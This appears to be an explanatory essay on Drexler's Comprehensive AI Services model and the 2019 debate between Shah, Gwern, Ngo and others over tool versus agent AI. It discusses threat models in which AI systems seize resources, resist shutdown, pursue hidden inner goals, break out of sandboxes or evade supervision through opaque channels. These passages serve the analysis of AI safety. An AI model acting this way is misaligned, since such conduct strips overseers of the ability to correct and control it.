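# Rohin Shah's 2019 assessment of Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and the debate over services and agents

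## Tool AI and Gwern's argument before 2019

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety) is a model of how very capable AI might arrive. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report that January, defined a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results on some task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler argued that a growing collection of services could do whatever people expect of a superintelligence, without anyone needing to build a single machine with goals of its own.

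The debate is over whether the most capable AI will look like that collection or like one unified agent. Much of the case for expecting disaster from advanced AI concerns the agent, because a system with a long-term goal has reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, unlike a system that translates a document and then halts. Shah expected services to come first, but thought that well-integrated systems would gradually replace them, task by task, once there was enough data and computing power. He found it reasonable to predict that even the integrated systems would keep to bounded tasks, though he worried that training might produce long-term planners inside them.

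People had argued about a version of this question since 2011, using the terms "tool AI" and "agent AI". The best-known argument against tool AI was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Readers raised it with Shah soon after he posted his summary.

### The agent picture

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual reference for the agent. In its purest form, the agent is a utility maximiser, an idealised decision maker that assigns a number to every possible outcome, calculates the expected average for each available action, and takes the action with the highest average. Drexler pointed out that this abstraction began as an idealised model of human decision makers and that writers on superintelligence later applied it to machines.

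Bostrom's stock example is an AI told to make paperclips. If it is clever enough, it can make more of them by fooling people, amassing resources and eventually turning whatever matter it can reach into paperclips. Having money and staying switched on would help it, as they would help with almost any long-term goal. Such aims are called convergent instrumental subgoals, and they are why Bostrom and others expected harm even from goals that look harmless. The argument applies to goal-directed systems, which choose actions because they lead to some outcome in the world, typically over a long time. An AI that only has to translate a page by noon gains very little from acquiring resources such as a data centre.

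Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a system that acts. The system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In supervised learning, people supply a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached, such as labeled photographs, and the system learns to predict the answers. In the debate over tools, supervised learning usually represents the tool and reinforcement learning the agent.

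### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that the agent picture left out the most ordinary kind of software. The idea goes back to a phone conversation of May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited into a transcript; Jaan Tallinn was a supporter of the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out a "Friendly" utility function before anyone built the agent. The fuller statement is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 11 May 2012. (Gwern dates it to May 2013, a year late.)

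The essay explains why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Karnofsky put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90% for an agent with a supposedly Friendly utility function, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that building such an agent would be the largest bet in history on an untested theory. So he looked for a kind of machine that would not require such a bet.

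Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. The program isn't designed to make anyone take a particular road, so it wouldn't trick the user into taking one. Karnofsky then generalised this into two sets of instructions, both of which begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, its likely effects and the next-best options, whereas the agent carries out the action.

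The proposal is attractive because all the intelligence is in the first step, which is the same for tools and agents. If programmers can separate the two steps in the code, they can leave out the execution without losing any of that intelligence. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all the software of the time. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence itself consists of listing options and scoring them before acting, in which case the two steps could also be separated in much more capable systems.

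### The human check as a bottleneck

Gwern argues that agents beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. His essay was online under its present title by August 2017, but he has kept adding to it, so some of the current text was not part of the argument before 2019. The later material includes a footnote on a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommendation system, a passage on Pentagon white papers from that year, a link to Drexler's report, and remarks on GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models from the 2020s. The two main arguments do not depend on these additions.

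In the market, a tool is at a disadvantage because a person has to approve its output. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to make this argument. If a step that takes a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows without limit, the factor approaches 1/(1 − p). Removing a step that takes 10% of the time therefore raises output by about 11% (the essay gives 10%, which is the saving in time), and no improvement to that step can raise output further.

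Suppose a trading program needs human approval for each decision, and each decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the person. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total to 1.1 seconds, which is 1.8 times faster overall. Even an infinitely fast program would only cut it to one second, doubling the firm's speed. Removing the person would also only double the speed at first. But once the program is ten times faster, removing the person cuts the time from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, an elevenfold gain, and once the program is a hundred times faster, the gain is about a hundredfold. The firm therefore has more to gain from removing the person each time the program gets faster. At some point, Gwern argues, a firm will accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects, provided that it is quick or cheap.

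Human errors, like human delays, matter more as the program improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings. A supervisor who rarely has to intervene also loses the skill to do so, like a driver who follows satellite directions without watching the route, and eventually provides little real oversight.

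Gwern allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow the move to agents or even stop it in places. Amdahl's law also implies that removing the human saves little time when other steps are much slower, which the essay does not bring out. If a chemist spends an hour reading a tool's suggestion for a new drug and the trial that follows takes a thousand hours, removing the chemist makes the process 0.1% faster. Human approval is a severe handicap in high-frequency trading, but it adds little delay to work that mostly involves waiting for events in the world, including a good deal of strategic decision-making.

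Karnofsky had heard a version of the market argument before he published, that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He did not deny it, but answered that a programmer reckless enough to unleash an agent for power would not install a Friendly utility function either, so the sensible response was security measures against such people. This works well as a reply to the Singularity Institute, but it gives no reason to think that tools will stay competitive with agents. It also treats the danger as one greedy programmer, whereas Gwern describes thousands of firms each removing one slow approval step.

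The market argument does not show that markets will produce an agent of Bostrom's sort, because a program can be autonomous and still do only one thing, like a trading program that nobody checks.

### Learning by choosing

Gwern puts more weight on the second argument, which is that tools will also be less intelligent. On this view, a system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and what to try next will learn more than one that takes whatever it receives. If tools were merely slower, a cautious society might accept the delay.

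The clearest case is active learning, where the algorithm picks which examples people should label. In a toy problem, points lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one class to the left of an unknown cut and the other to the right, and the algorithm has to locate the cut to within an error of ε. If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them, since it has to wait for points to land close to the cut. If it chooses the points, it can get the midpoint labelled, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Each label halves the uncertainty, so it needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000, and for one in a million, 20 instead of a million. The gain comes entirely from choosing which points to label, but it is this large because the toy problem has one clean cut and no wrong labels, which is rarely true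 of real data.

Many of the essay's other examples follow the same pattern. A clinical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial does. A customer who looks at two random queues and joins the shorter one does far better than a customer who picks a queue blindly, though looking at three or more adds little. Gwern finds similar gains from making choices at every level of a neural network, including which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute before answering, how large a step to take in training, and which architecture to use.

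Systems that act on an environment can also learn from experience that a fixed dataset lacks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it to positions that no human game contained. For a robot arm, a fixed dataset can fail altogether. A large number of random arm movements would probably not include a single successful grip, because a grip takes a long run of finely adjusted motions. A learner with only a recording of those movements would have no grip to imitate, but one that can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again will learn to grip. Gwern grants that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

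Karnofsky had anticipated this objection too. His tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, it can report this, explain why, and leave people to collect the data, or it can use a few simple actions that its designers have approved in advance. As trust grew, people could stop reviewing one kind of request after another. This would work, and it would preserve most of the learning gain. But Karnofsky thereby concedes much of Gwern's argument, because a person who reviews each request is a bottleneck in the sense of Amdahl's law, and dropping the reviews one by one is the gradual move toward agents that Gwern predicts.

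Gwern also offers a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to take no action except communicating, which makes it a tool. It therefore does as well as the tool where other actions are useless and better where they are useful. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting does not help, and a long enough time horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern adds that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

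The proof is sound but rather weak. It shows only that the best member of a large set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller set inside it. Developers get whatever their training finds on a finite budget, not the best member, and a larger set is harder to search. A chess program that can also send e-mail includes, as a special case, the chess program that cannot, but nobody would expect the ability to send e-mail to improve its chess. The argument therefore depends on its examples, which are good evidence that choosing helps in many particular cases.

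### From choosing data to pursuing goals

A system that chooses its own data does not necessarily pursue anything in the world. The essay defines actions very broadly. They include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, which engineers usually train by the same method as the rest of the network. An active learner goes a little further. It scores unlabelled photographs by how much it would learn from their labels, requests the label for the top one, and repeats. Avoiding shutdown would not raise any of those scores, because shutdown is not among the options it compares. In the example of the line, the only possible actions are the points between 0 and 1.

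AlphaGo and the robot arm do choose actions for the sake of a later result. Even so, the result lies within one game or one grip, after which everything starts again. Shah made this point about the reinforcement learning of the time in general: it ran in episodes, so one should expect goal-directed behaviour within an episode and not beyond it. (Richard Ngo, whose *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) appeared within days of Shah's summary, would press the case of an AI chief executive, whose task lasts for years.)

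So a system can have agency in the sense of choosing what to look at without having it in the sense of pursuing long-term goals, though the first may still lead to the second. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom imagines a tool whose internal search has become so powerful that it plans how to conduct the search. Such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. How seriously to take this scenario depends on what the tool is searching. A search over batches of training data cannot produce that plan, but a search over everything one can do with an internet connection might. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats agency and power-seeking as two separate spectrums, which seems the right way to read the dispute. Gwern's examples are strong evidence that useful systems will become somewhat more agentic, but much weaker evidence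 about whether they will seek power.

The "want" in the essay's title is mostly a figure of speech for pressure on buyers and engineers. An earlier post with a similar name, *Tools want to become agents*, used the word more literally. An owner might ask a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources the owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do something finite and then stop would not create agents that never stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be dangerous. This argument does cover long-term goals, but only if the tool already searches over plans of every kind, including plans about itself.

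Shah accepted a moderate version of the market argument. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he thought it quite likely that economic efficiency would make a superintelligent AI goal-directed by default. But he added that this was "not set in stone", and that researchers should look for other designs that are just as efficient. He also noticed that "agent" meant something narrower in Drexler's report than in Gwern's essay. If an agent is anything that acts in the real world, services can be agents, as factory robots already are. Drexler was arguing only against a single system that can learn any task and optimises a long-term goal. A world of services can therefore do without human approval where speed is needed, so most of the market argument does not apply to it.

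Shah replied to the argument from intelligence that an agent's supposed advantage is its ability to improve its own thinking, and that in Drexler's model separate services do the improving. One service can select the training data for another, a third can tune the training, and a fourth can design the next network, and each stops when its job is finished. Active learning supports his reply, because a reduction from a thousand labels to ten is the same whether the component that chooses the examples is part of the learner or separate from it.

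The saving is the same, however, only if the chooser can see what the learner is unsure about. Separate services share only the information their designers thought to pass between them, which leaves out some that would have helped. Shah sided with Gwern's essay against Drexler on this point, and expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

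## January 2019, Drexler's report and Shah's assessment

Drexler arrived at the idea of separate services by looking at how people already build AI. Researchers take a problem, decide what range of designs to search, choose a measure of success and run an optimisation method, which produces a system that does one job. Drexler asked what would happen as machines took over more of this work. Scott Alexander restated the question in *Book Review* (2019): "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

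The report is about 200 pages long and grew out of documents that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Its forty sections overlap a good deal. Shah had seen earlier drafts, but he still read the report three or four times before posting his summary because, he said, he had a lot of trouble understanding it.

### Automating AI research

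Drexler's central argument assumes that progress in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks, so progress in AI will let people automate and speed up AI research too. Anyone who expects superintelligence has probably already accepted the initial assumption, and the conclusion holds regardless of which tasks are automated first or how long that takes.

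By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better training settings, learning rules and network designs. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He thought even narrow automation would matter, because researchers could build and test new ideas much sooner.

Once services do AI research, the results improve the services themselves. One service might find a better training method, which developers then use on a service that designs chips. The new chips speed up the search for training methods. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured a single machine rewriting itself. In Drexler's version no system has to modify itself, and Shah called the process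 recursive technological improvement to distinguish it from recursive self-improvement.

Drexler thought that the self-rewriting machine would be harder to build. It would have to contain components for every part of AI research, from designing algorithms to running tests, combine them, and operate on its own. The components would be just as useful outside the machine, and developers could use them there before anyone had managed to combine them.

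Because Drexler kept research separate from its products, he could also reply to the worry, central to Gwern's essay, that human approval is too slow. Basic research yields algorithms and training methods, which affect nobody until someone applies them, so it can run fast with little human guidance. Applications need much more guidance, but providing it is part of the job, since somebody has to find out what the client wants. The reply holds only while nothing in the research loop acts on the outside world.

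Even a very large stock of services would leave out tasks that nobody had foreseen. Drexler answers that general intelligence amounts to the ability to develop new capabilities, and that this ability can itself be a service. If no existing service can do a client's task, the service-creating service trains a new system or combines several old ones. In Shah's example, the service-creating service couldn't edit genomes, but it could create another service that learned how. The collection can then do any task, which is why Drexler calls it "comprehensive" where other writers would say "general".

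The service-creating service is the hardest one to think of as bounded. Drexler divides it into smaller jobs, such as interpreting a request, asking for clarification, proposing a design, attacking the design to find its flaws, and monitoring the product after release. A reader asked whether the model assumes that people can build a generally intelligent system and keep it to a bounded task. Shah said it does, with a caveat about the word "general", and he thought AI systems already worked this way. That is reasonable evidence about the systems of 2019 but much weaker evidence about a system that designs other systems.

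### Broad knowledge and a bounded task

Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe. A translation system receives a text, produces another text and stops. To do this extremely well, it might need to know a lot about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. For instance, a sentence in a chemistry patent may have two grammatical readings, only one of which describes a possible reaction. More knowledge of the world improves the translation, but it doesn't give the system another task once the translation is done.

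Drexler adds that if developers optimise the system for efficiency as well as quality, training will tend to remove any computation that doesn't improve the translation. A system that spent time working out how to obtain more computers would be slower than one that didn't, and no better at translating. Developing the translator is also a task with an end, so the same reasoning applies to the service that builds it.

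The translation example shows that a system can know a lot without pursuing wide-ranging goals, a distinction missing from much of the older writing on superintelligence. But translation is an unusually favourable case, because the system only has to produce a text. If a service runs a company's supply chain, a plan to obtain more resources might well improve its results.

### Why few people would want an AGI agent

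Drexler uses the term "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent" for the single long-term optimiser he argues against. He doesn't claim that such agents are impossible, but he expects that people who already had comprehensive services would see little point in building one, because AI systems are valuable for the services they provide and these people would already have them all.

This shows that an agent would be unnecessary, but people often replace things that work with things that work better or cost less. So Drexler also needs to show that the agent wouldn't perform better, and several sections of the report are relevant to this.

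An agent would need all the same abilities as a collection of services, integrated into a single autonomous system, so having one name and one boundary doesn't make it simpler. Its designers would also have to find a goal that gave it a reason to do every useful task and no others, whereas the designers of a service have to specify only one task.

Drexler also thinks that strong optimisation typically narrows an AI system, because optimising for a task concentrates the system's capabilities on that task and usually reduces the resources it consumes. People tend to imagine instead that the harder developers optimise an AI, the more general and powerful it becomes. Shah illustrated Drexler's point by saying that engineers optimise a racecar for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and that nobody builds a generally capable vehicle.

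Drexler also appeals to the division of labour. Today's superhuman abilities, such as designing and building an airliner, belong to organisations of specialists. He expects broad AI capabilities to come from combining focused ones in the same way, and notes that even systems trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally. I think that last observation favours his opponents at least as much, because if a single network develops its own specialists during training, a developer can get the benefits of specialisation without designing separate services.

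Drexler argues that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, even if each of its members does. This is his reply to the objection that the collection of services, taken as a whole, is an AGI agent under another name. For example, suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function u for the group would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible, even though each service has a utility function of its own.

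The argument is correct, but it establishes less than one might hope. Services that one company has trained for one purpose may agree on nearly everything, and the group would then behave much like a single agent. A group can also do great harm without maximising anything, as countries do in an arms race. Drexler recognises much of this. He expects that human organisations using AI services will eagerly pursue resources and power, and he warns that services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. He also calls for further study of the conditions that would keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

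### What Shah accepted and what he disputed

Most of what Shah posted in January was a summary in Drexler's terms, which is easy to mistake for Shah's own position. His opinions appear in two bracketed remarks, in the comments, and in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of safety research. In the newsletter he said that he "broadly" bought the general view, "with a few nitpicks", and that it had long informed his views.

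He was much less sure what anyone should do about it. Safety researchers were already working on preference learning, in which a system learns what people want from their judgements of its behaviour, and on recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people make those judgements. Shah thought both would be useful in a world of services, because developers would still have to specify what each service should do. On this view, researchers would not need to change their agenda much, even though the report changes the picture of the future a good deal.

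Shah thought the services model was more likely than any single rival, but not more likely than all of them combined. The services model extends existing trends, whereas its rivals need something new, such as a complete map of a human brain or one learning algorithm that works for everything. If someone did find that algorithm, he expected them to build an agent, because services would not yet have captured the economic benefits.

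One of the "nitpicks" concerned Drexler's stress on the point that learning and competence are separable. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and a released version of an AI system can likewise be fixed software that no longer learns. Shah replied that safety researchers were typically worried about systems that learn or plan while they are running. Some developers train systems to be good at learning, and others let systems keep learning after release. Even a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could do its own planning if it can work through a plan step by step in an external memory.

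Shah's objection seems right to me. A chess program's code stays the same throughout a game, yet the program finds moves its programmers never considered. Freezing the software ensures that the search method won't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't limit what the search will find.

A commenter also disputed the claim that optimisation weeds out strange plans, such as breaking out of a restricted environment. The commenter thought breaking out would be easy because such environments are full of holes that their designers don't know how to recognise. Shah answered that, in the world the services model describes, a system becomes competent at something only through experience. It would have to attempt several breakouts before it got good at them, and training would discourage them because the early attempts would fail. The commenter replied that an algorithm with this limitation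 wouldn't be very intelligent, since people can sometimes see that a good plan must exist in unfamiliar territory and carry it out on the first try. The commenter concluded that people would still have a strong incentive to build something better. Shah called this the crux for many people and said he was quite unsure about it.

His other bracketed remark was about end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of assembling it from separately designed parts. In older image-recognition systems, a component that engineers designed by hand found edges and textures, and another classified them. In an end-to-end system, a single network goes from pixels to labels, and training adjusts all of its layers when it gets a label wrong. Shah took the lesson of deep learning to be that end-to-end training works better wherever it is possible. This shift had already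 happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics.

Shah agreed that services would probably come first, because structured designs tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But once people could build a monolithic AGI agent, he expected it to outperform the services at most tasks. This conflicts with Drexler's view that such an agent would offer "no compelling value."

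### The emails between Shah and Drexler

Drexler responded by email, and Shah posted an edited selection with his permission. Drexler attributed the belief that agents are naturally more integrated, flexible or efficient to an "illusion of simplicity", which comes from hiding the mechanism inside an opaque box. He argued that some mechanism must integrate the abilities inside an agent, and that engineers could presumably use the same mechanism to connect services. Services could exchange information as vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks use internally, and developers could jointly train services that often work together.

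Drexler also thought that end-to-end training had succeeded on narrow tasks. An image classifier has one input and one output, so there is one result to train on. A broad set of abilities involves many different inputs and outputs, so it has no single "end to end". He expected few direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and he attributed this to the tasks themselves rather than to the limits of human minds.

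Shah then stated his claim more carefully, saying that for any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque and well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services. He meant only performance at the task, and granted that the collection of services would cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

Besides the record of deep learning, Shah offered some looser evidence. Academics who work in two fields sometimes make large contributions by carrying ideas from one to the other, which suggests that links between fields are useful. People also understand one another intuitively far better than explicit theories of psychology explain them, despite all the work put into those theories. Shah guessed that people break large tasks into parts because their brains and experience are limited, and that a machine with more of both wouldn't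 need to. He admitted that he didn't know how to argue further for this view.

Deep learning's record is the strongest of these, though it mostly concerns one task at a time, as Drexler had pointed out. The psychology example is weaker, because in physics the explicit theories are far better than anyone's intuitions. One commenter proposed a more direct test: training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthened the connections. Strong connections would suggest that what a network learns for one task can help with even a very different one.

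Shah also replied with an argument about safety that doesn't depend on who is right about performance. A modular system is easier to supervise because its services communicate through clearly defined channels. Drexler accepts that each service may be opaque, but people can still restrict what information it receives, and so limit what it could know. They can also watch which other services it calls on, or supply an ability from outside so that the service doesn't need to develop it. If developers connect the services in the ways Drexler suggested in his answer on performance, they lose much of this safety advantage. A vector passing between two networks may carry information that nobody can read, which makes it harder to tell what a service doesn't know or whether it is behaving maliciously.

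Another commenter described a case in between, in which a translator, a spelling corrector and several text classifiers all rely on one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed there is a spectrum and said he rarely meant a strict dichotomy. He worried that the shared model would gradually become harder for people to interpret.

The correspondence led Shah to divide the dispute into two questions, whether AI systems will be transparent and modular or opaque and integrated, and whether integrated systems, if they come, will have the long-term goals of the classic AGI agent. He had been using "monolithic AGI agent" to cover both ideas, and now dropped the phrase.

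Shah plainly disagreed with Drexler about integration, but he wasn't sure they disagreed much about long-term goals, since he thought integrated systems might well keep to bounded tasks. The classic risks seemed to him to come from a different sort of optimisation, the human ability to enter a new domain and do well in it very quickly. He said he didn't understand this ability well.

Shah still worried about inner optimisers. Developers train a system by searching for one that performs well on the training examples, and the search may find a system that has a goal of its own and performs well because doing so happens to serve that goal. During training, it would look the same as a system that simply does the task. In new situations, its goal may no longer lead it to do the task, and it would then have all the usual dangers of a goal-directed agent. Drexler's point about efficiency is a partial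 answer, since a goal that does nothing for the task wastes computation, but it doesn't help where pursuing a goal is the most efficient way to do the task. Shah said he didn't know what Drexler thought about the problem.

### Superintelligence without long-term goals

Shah had been working independently on the question of long-term goals and was then publishing a series of posts arguing that a superintelligent AI need not be goal-directed. The bibliography in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* dates one of them, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, to 7 January 2019. The newsletter issue that featured Drexler's report also covered that post.

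The series criticised coherence arguments. If a decision maker's choices don't fit any utility function, someone can in principle offer it a sequence of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. A superintelligence would presumably avoid this, so it should look like a utility maximiser. Shah argued that it doesn't follow that the system would be goal-directed, because a utility function can assign values to entire histories of the world, and any behaviour maximises some function of that kind. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does so and 0 to all others. Drexler likewise notes that trivial agents can easily satisfy the formal conditions for rationality.

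Shah then considered other reasons to expect goal-directed AI. People have goals and will want machines that help achieve them, but this implies only that the person and the machine together should be goal-directed. In mathematical terms, reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward, but the systems of the time learned from experience and didn't plan over the long term. Evolution produced goal-directed animals, which Shah took as a good reason not to build AI by evolution. He mostly agreed that a goal-directed AI could exceed human performance, but answered that other designs might too.

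His examples of those other designs were AI that infers and follows human norms, corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, and bounded services like Drexler's. One can describe each of these as maximising some utility function, but Shah thought the description unhelpful because it suggests that a slight error in the function would be fatal. He wanted safe behaviour to be part of how the system reasons, so there would be no function to get slightly wrong. The posts give little idea of how to build such a system, and are more persuasive as an argument for trying to find one.

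These posts help explain Shah's answer to a reader who asked whether Drexler was saying that nobody will ever need to design a human-friendly superintelligent agent. Shah doubted that Drexler would claim this strongly, but wouldn't have been surprised if Drexler thought it a serious possibility. Shah himself gave it relatively low credence. He gave much more credence to the claim that nobody will ever need to design a human-friendly superintelligent *goal-directed* agent, though he put no numbers on either. Shah expected integrated systems to win in the end, so he thought that people would probably have to make some very capable unified system safe, but that this system might follow norms or accept correction without pursuing any long-term goal.

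## The 2019 objections of Ngo and Wei Dai, and Shah's answers

Shah disagreed with Drexler mainly about which design would perform better. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought the services model had a safety problem as well as a performance problem, and that fixing either would make the other worse. He had been discussing the model with Drexler for several months, and he wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* before reading Shah's summary.

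Ngo argues that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure that it is safe on its own, but the weaker each service is, the harder it is to combine many of them into something that can compete with a unified agent. For example, a service that only reads X-rays is easy to trust, but running a hospital would take hundreds of such narrow services and some way of coordinating them. A single service that could run the whole hospital wouldn't need that coordination, but it would have to make plans, spend money and deal with people, and it is much less clear what would constrain it.

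Ngo accepted that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. A system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. His doubts were about what comes after that. He made three claims, and meant the second and third to hold even if Drexler was right about the first.

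### Whether the first superhuman system will be an agent

Ngo first argues that the earliest strongly superhuman system will probably be an agent with open-ended goals, because humans, the only example of general intelligence so far, are such agents. He thinks this precedent is especially relevant if AI progress comes mostly from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as in evolution, rather than from careful design.

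Shah preferred a different precedent, the development of earlier technologies. Ngo answered that past technologies had resembled neither a unified agent nor a distributed system that can do every human task, so evolution was still the more relevant case. Shah said little more in reply than "I disagree". He called the argument "reference class tennis" and agreed that evolution deserved some weight. A commenter gave a reply that is probably better, that the result of a search depends on what it selects for. Evolution selected organisms that reproduce, which tend to be agents, whereas AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers, which may well be services.

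Ngo also argued that many complex tasks, such as writing his post, don't divide into separable parts. For most of the writing, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. It came from conversations and essays, drew on broad background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the post, or what the two would send each other.

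He meant that insisting on parts whose roles and connections people can understand will be uncompetitive, because people aren't clever enough to know what the best parts are. A capable system could still have parts. But if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. Shah did not dispute this, which is close to his own view of end-to-end training.

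Even when tasks can be separated, people use most of the same mental faculties for all of them. Ngo thought it would be more efficient to merge services that need similar faculties, and more efficient still if the merged system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, since nobody would have to retrain it. Such a system would no longer be a service in any useful sense. This is a good argument for integration but a weaker one for open-ended goals, because a system could learn a new task in a minute, do it, and stop.

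Ngo's last reason was that researchers think in terms of individuals with goals and will favour designs of that kind. Shah found this weak because most of the researchers he knew, including those working on reinforcement learning, thought concretely about the systems they were building. The field also had a long history of other approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Ngo offered to withdraw the point if most researchers took supervised learning as seriously as reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence. Shah replied that they had good reasons not to, mainly that supervised learning is limited to human performance.

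### The redundant chief executive

Ngo's second claim is that even a superintelligent system of services will behave much more like an agent than Drexler expects. Suppose one AI gives a chief executive strategic advice and another carries it out. Once the executive can't improve on the work of either AI, the company has no reason to keep them in the role. The two services then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

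In section 27 of his report, Drexler grants that competition will push people to hand "tactical" decisions to machines in areas like missile defence and financial trading, where a slow response loses. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a slowly chosen strategy can still include fast responses. For example, planners have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a swift counterstrike. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one on instinct. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

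This is a good answer to the worry about delay, which was the basis of Gwern's market argument. But Ngo's executive is redundant because they lack skill, and someone who can't improve a plan may not be able to tell whether it is good. The executive still provides a veto. Drexler argues for keeping it on the grounds that nobody can be confident that the AI will choose as people would want, so giving up control of ever higher decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. That would persuade a cautious board, though perhaps not one whose competitors had taken the risk and were doing well.

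Shah was closer to Drexler on this point. He agreed that people would leave the loop in surgery and military uses that need quick reactions, but he "weakly" expected them to stay in it for nearly all important decisions, at least until AI had helped to cure cancer, solve climate change and end global poverty. He compared this to using Google Maps, where he nearly always follows the directions but checks that the route isn't closed. He thought companies with AI chief executives wouldn't necessarily outcompete the rest, because a human chief executive could leave most of the thinking to an AI adviser and only have to check that the result made sense.

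Ngo thought that being "in the loop" in this sense was irrelevant. The AI would do what chief executives do now, and the humans would be like a board of directors, ready to stop it. Shah answered that people have significantly more control over today's chief executives than they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

This did not much reassure Ngo, who regarded chief executives as the most maximiser-like humans. They have a clear measure of success, and they can expand into new countries, influence politics and change the lives of millions of employees. They also deal with events that no training set covers, such as a hurricane hitting a factory. An AI that did the job well might care about moral limits, or it might just be constrained by public opinion for now, and people might have no way of knowing which. Shah agreed that such a system would be risky, but still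 thought it markedly different from a literal maximiser. He said he was confused about whether a very good AI chief executive would be optimising for an open-ended goal.

### The overseer and the time limit

A system of services also needs something to combine them when a new task comes up, which Ngo called the overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and he suspected that it would have to operate over arbitrarily long periods to see complicated plans through. If training gave it a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

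Broad understanding didn't worry Shah, since Drexler's translator has that too. He agreed that an overseer with long-term goals would be dangerous. People could still monitor it, but they would be monitoring an intelligent opponent. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services, in which case the real disagreement would be over how well such an overseer could compete. Shah said he would make this argument.

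Shah had also said that a service can be a perfectly rational maximiser as long as its utility function is bounded. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize extra resources if it realised it could, and Shah said it would. By "bounded" he meant a time limit. The hope was that the service would have no way to seize a lot of resources and use them productively before the time ran out.

This answer makes a service's safety depend on its ability, as Ngo's dilemma predicts. A person couldn't break into a data centre's computers and use them to work on a problem within an hour, but a much more capable system might. So the same time limit gives less protection as the service improves, except on tasks like translation.

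### Where research should go

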